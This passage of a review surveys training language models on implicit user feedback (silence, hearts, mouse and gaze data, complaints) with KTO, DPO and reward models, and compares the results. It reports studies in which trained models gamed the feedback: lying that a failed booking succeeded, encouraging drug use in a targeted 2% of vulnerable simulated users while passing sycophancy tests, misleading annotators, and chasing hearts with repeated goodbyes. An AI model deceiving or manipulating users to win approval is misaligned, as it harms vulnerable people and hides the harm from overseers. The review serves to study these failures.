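Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as bad, and several older methods also avoid doing that. On UltraFeedback, the advantage over treating silence as bad was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users reacted and only 0.10 when 90% did. Real reaction rates are far below 10%.

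KTO could in principle use the same weights, by counting a silent answer as good with weight w and bad with weight 1 − w. Because KTO's factor doesn't depend on the label, the upward and downward pushes would partly cancel. The silent factual answer would get a net downward push of 36% of the usual size, and the silent chat answer a net upward push of 38%. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, and instead used their reward model for reinforcement learning.

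### Mouse movements and gaze

A signal that every user produces would avoid much of the problem with silence. Chang and colleagues recorded paid workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking while they talked to chatbots about topics they had chosen. After removing 24 workers for poor-quality data, the researchers had 59 workers and 1,336 tasks, including 695 in which workers compared two answers side by side. Just 27 workers did 80% of the tasks.

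Reward models that read only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding recordings of mouse movement and gaze raised this to 64%. The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data, especially for long answers, because people have to move the mouse to scroll.

The 64% figure is probably a little high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Even without that problem, the standard error with 695 comparisons is nearly 2 points. Still, the signal seems real. Unlike a thumbs-up, it is available for every answer, but it gives less information about each one.

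They then used the predicted preferences to make pairs and trained eight language models on them with DPO. On the study's measure of relative quality, the average improvement rose from 0.12 with the text-only reward model to 0.35 with the recordings. The participants had agreed to be recorded and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so recordings of ordinary users may give a weaker signal of their preferences.

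### What happened when researchers trained on user signals

Three of these studies used KTO to train models on feedback from real people. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reported in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* that the feedback they extracted was useful. Liu and colleagues used the same approach as a baseline. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) compared KTO with two alternatives.

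| Study | Signal | Training |
|---|---|---|
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* | Praise and complaints in chat logs | KTO |
| Liu and colleagues | Praise and complaints in chat logs | KTO, compared with SFT |
| Chen and colleagues | Follow-up messages from paid players of a game | KTO, SFT on good answers, and reinforcement learning |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts from Meta AI users | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
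| Wang and colleagues | Simulated copying | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| Chang and colleagues | Mouse and gaze | Reward model, then DPO on pairs |

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO and compared this with SFT on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen prompts. They tested the models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, which uses harder questions from real users:

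| Model and test | Before | KTO on LMSYS | KTO on WildChat | SFT on new answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 | 6.19 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 | 5.96 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 | 56.2 |

KTO did not improve Vicuna, which could already hold a conversation, and made it worse on the harder questions. Mistral did improve, but it started so low that the improvement may have come mainly from learning how a chatbot answers. Mistral gained much more from WildChat, where GPT models had written the answers, than from LMSYS, where a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna had written most of them. This suggests that the quality of the logged answers mattered at least as much as the users' reactions.

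SFT had an unfair advantage here, since GPT-4o-mini's answers are better than most of those in the logs. But a team that can afford to generate such answers has the same advantage in practice.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in response to each complaint. Training on the rewritten WildChat answers raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score to 23.4. The researchers conclude that this feedback is a noisy learning signal.

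Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute that conclusion and blame the evaluation. They had models revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model fixed 89% of problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, while a small model fixed 53% and 26%. But in cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

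The result is weaker than it looks because another AI judge decided what counted as fixed. On real conversations, that judge agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher on answers with planted errors (a kappa of 0.81), and complaints still helped there. However, the judge chose correctly 81% of the time with the small model's revisions, so the supposed blind spot isn't universal.

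These experiments tested the content of complaints and didn't train a model. KTO keeps only the fact that the user complained, so "This should use pandas, not numpy" becomes one bad label on the whole answer, and the correction is lost.

### Learning from a simple game

Chen and colleagues had the clearest success, in a setting where feedback is easy to interpret. Over several turns, a person described several abstract shapes and a model, IDEFICS2-8B, had to select them. The original version of the same model then judged from the person's later messages whether each selection had been good. Even a model that can't do the task can easily understand messages such as "try again".

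After six rounds of play and retraining, the share of games completed rose from 31% to 82%. The team tested the untrained model again in the final round, and it completed 33%, so the gain wasn't due to people learning how to talk to the model.

That gain came from SFT on the good answers alone. KTO, which also used the bad ones, did worst of the three methods, and one KTO version broke down and began writing impossible commands such as "Deselect select". Chen and colleagues suggest that bad labels helped little because ruling out one selection leaves a huge number of other possible ones.

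This result doesn't settle how well ordinary KTO performs, because the researchers added an entropy term and length normalisation to its loss. They also continued from the previous round's model each time, whereas the other methods started afresh, and they say that more tuning might have helped. But a team with a steady supply of user feedback would want to retrain repeatedly, and the result is a warning that KTO may not work well when used that way.

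### Hearts at Meta

In the largest test on real users, Han and colleagues first trained a reward model instead of training the policy directly on single labels. They trained it on a million messages to predict whether each would receive a heart, oversampling messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples. Counting messages without a heart as zero is reasonable here because the model predicts reactions, not satisfaction. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

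The team then used reinforcement learning on Llama3-70B with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two had learned from annotators' pairs. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the results were:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
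| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase adds about 280 per million messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same users.

The answers became more cheerful, and the trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking.

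Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with longer-term use. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People may both give hearts and return because they liked the product from the start, so this correlation doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts will bring people back.

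### When users approve of harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to test whether the same kind of training could produce more serious harm than saying goodbye too often. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers as those users might, and the highest- and lowest-rated conversations became the good and bad examples for training.

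The researchers chose situations in which a user might approve of a bad answer. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use in therapy-like chats when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see, the model told them the booking had succeeded. It also nudged undecided users towards harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

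In the therapy chats, the team then made only 2% of the simulated users open to this kind of influence. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

Under KTO's formula, a harmful answer can become more likely for the 2% of users who mostly label it good, even if the other 98% label it bad. This happens when the conversation shows what kind of user is writing, because the policy can then respond differently to each group. If the policy couldn't tell users apart, the harmful answer would get 98 bad labels for every 2 good ones, and its probability would fall.

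The mitigations were disappointing:

- **Safety data.** Even when examples from two safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy chats fell only a little. The model did look better on standard safety tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.
- **Filtering.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.
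- **Using filtered conversations as bad examples.** This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter worked best throughout.

Tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often failed to detect the trained models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the models scored no differently than before training.

The main weakness of this evidence is that all the users were simulated. The researchers designed the situations to reward bad behaviour, and the users' background often hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without those hints. The evidence shows that a model can find and exploit such users if doing so wins their approval. How often real users would reward such behaviour is unknown.

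The problem is not specific to KTO either. Williams and colleagues used KTO as a stand-in for stronger methods, and found similar behaviour in early tests with a method that trains only on the best answers.

### Would pairs avoid the problem?

Collecting pairs from the same users would still reward flattery, and could make it easier to learn. Suppose flattery makes a good answer one point more appealing, the same gap as in the earlier example about the capital of France. A thumbs-up becomes only slightly more likely, because most users would have clicked it anyway, but the flattering version wins 73% of direct comparisons with the plain one.

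Pairs from paid annotators are somewhat safer, though the pair format has little to do with it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

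Feedback also depends on what the rater can see. A user who doesn't know that a booking tool failed will prefer "Your flight is booked" to an error message, whether they are rating single answers or choosing between two. An annotator who can see the tool's output could catch the false claim with a single good-or-bad label.
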